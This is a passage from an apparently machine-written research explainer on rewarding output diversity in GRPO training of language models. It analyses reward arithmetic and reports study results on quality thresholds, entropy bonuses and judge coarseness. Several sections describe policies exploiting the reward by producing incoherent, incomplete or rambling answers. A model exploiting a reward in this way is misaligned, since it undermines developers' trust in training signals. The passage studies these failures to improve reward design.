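The researchers then rewarded differences in approach, as counted by an LLM judge. This is the experiment in which the training judge underestimated how much variety the policy had lost. A judge not used in training found an average of 2.30 approaches in 16 correct solutions before training, 1.79 after plain GRPO and between 1.43 and 1.50 after training with the difference reward. The difference reward therefore left less variety than plain GRPO, although accuracy was slightly higher.

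### Paying for odd answers

Even with an accurate measure of difference, the policy can learn to write bad answers if the quality score is too coarse. Suppose one of the two distinct stories in the first example is good, and the other ignores the request and trails off halfway. If the judge gives both a 7, both get +1.73, and the policy learns to write more stories like each of them. Training then favours the unfinished story over the six competent near-copies, even though a careful reader would rank it last.

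Finer grading helps less than one might expect, because multiplication lets an answer make up for low quality by being different. If the judge lowers the bad story's score to 4, its reward is 4, while each near-copy still earns 2. The mean reward is 2.875, so the bad story keeps a positive advantage. The judge would have to score it below about 2.7 before training discouraged it. Scores below zero, which many reward models produce, cause the opposite problem. A distinct answer that scores −2 keeps the whole penalty, while six near-copies with the same score would get only −0.57 each, so training would favour the copies.

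An experiment by Yang and colleagues comes close to the first of these failures. They trained models only on mathematics problems that the models had already solved in all eight attempts. To break the resulting ties, one of their methods added a judge's score for how distinctive each solution's approach was. In tied groups, this score alone decided the advantages, as ARBOR's rubric scores did. Qwen3-4B then averaged 35.1 on eight tests, 3.6 points lower than after ordinary GRPO, and Qwen3-1.7B averaged 28.0, which was 1.0 point lower. Both averages were also slightly lower than before this training. The researchers measured accuracy but not variety, so the policies may have become more varied as they became less accurate.

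### A minimum standard for quality

One safeguard is to reward difference only in answers above a certain quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) use a deliberately coarse quality score for this. An LLM judge and simple rules check whether a story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no remarks about the writing task. The score is the share of these three checks that the story passes, or −1 if the text is malformed. The judge also labels each story's genre, style, tone and named characters or places. A story that passes at least two checks gets up to 1 extra point if its labels are rare in its group of ten.

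The threshold isn't strict. A complete story that ignores the prompt scores 0.67 for quality and can earn a full point for difference, for a total of 1.67. That is more than the 1.3 that a story might earn if it passes every check but resembles the others. Still, 98% of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's stories followed the prompt. Three raters compared its stories with those from a model trained with a version of direct preference optimisation that favours unusual examples.

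| Method | Quality, 1 to 5 | Diversity, 1 to 5 | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward with a quality threshold | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 |
| Preference training that favours unusual stories | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 |

The second method's stories were the most varied by embedding distance, but fewer than 2% of them were complete. The raters did not find them especially diverse, perhaps because incoherent stories don't seem like real alternatives.

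GRPO with the difference reward produced only about half of the added variety. The researchers had first trained the model further on novels and other fiction, which raised the average share of genres, tones and styles that appeared in each group from 45% to 56%. GRPO raised it to 67%. When they applied GRPO directly to the original model, the share reached only 48%. A difference reward evidently works much better on a model that already produces a wide range of stories.

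Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, object to rewarding original answers at all, because reinforcing an original answer makes it common. They use GRPO to train one model to write a short hint for each prompt, and a second, frozen model writes the answers. On average, 22.8 of 64 answers to a NoveltyBench prompt were good, distinct from one another and unlike the second model's usual ones. Two methods that reward the answers directly, one of them DARLING, produced 16.4 and 7.6 such answers. A reward model scored the quality of the answers, and an LLM judge scored only the hints.

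### When more exploration makes a policy worse

A developer can also encourage exploration without comparing answers, by adding a reward for high entropy or removing the KL penalty. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both while using GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B as a judge. The model read two answers, reasoned about them and earned a reward of 1 for naming the better one. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on six tests.

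| Test | Standard settings | Entropy bonus added | KL penalty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 60.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.2 | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 71.7 | 69.8 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 42.4 | 48.3 |

The entropy bonus lowered all six scores, and the policy's reasoning became longer and more repetitive. The largest drop, on FollowBenchEval, was about 12 of 205 pairs. Removing the penalty had mixed effects, most of them small, but the researchers still removed it for their 70-billion-parameter judge to encourage exploration.

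These results are evidence against encouraging exploration for its own sake, but weaker evidence against rewarding answers for being different. An entropy bonus rewards uncertainty about the next token, and a policy can earn it by rambling. The task also has one right verdict per pair, so variety could help only by improving the reasoning, whereas a request for a story has many good answers. Whitehouse and colleagues measured accuracy, so it is unclear whether either change made the substance of the reasoning more varied.

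### Coarse scores and variety

No study seems to have varied the coarseness of a judge's scores and directly measured how varied the trained policy's answers were. The comparison between rewarding code only for passing all tests and rewarding it for the share of tests passed came close, but it used no judge and measured variety only indirectly, through pass@16.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures diversity directly in models trained with different types of reward. A model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while one rewarded for correct code kept 88%. The paper concludes that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. But the models were also trained on different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how finely the rewards were graded.

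Rewarding answers for being different has increased variety when combined with a two-level validity test in GAPO, a five-value quality score for short stories, and a continuous quality score in DARLING. A policy can therefore become more varied under a coarse quality score if another part of the reward favours variety. No one has yet tested whether the same policy would have kept more good alternatives under a finer score.
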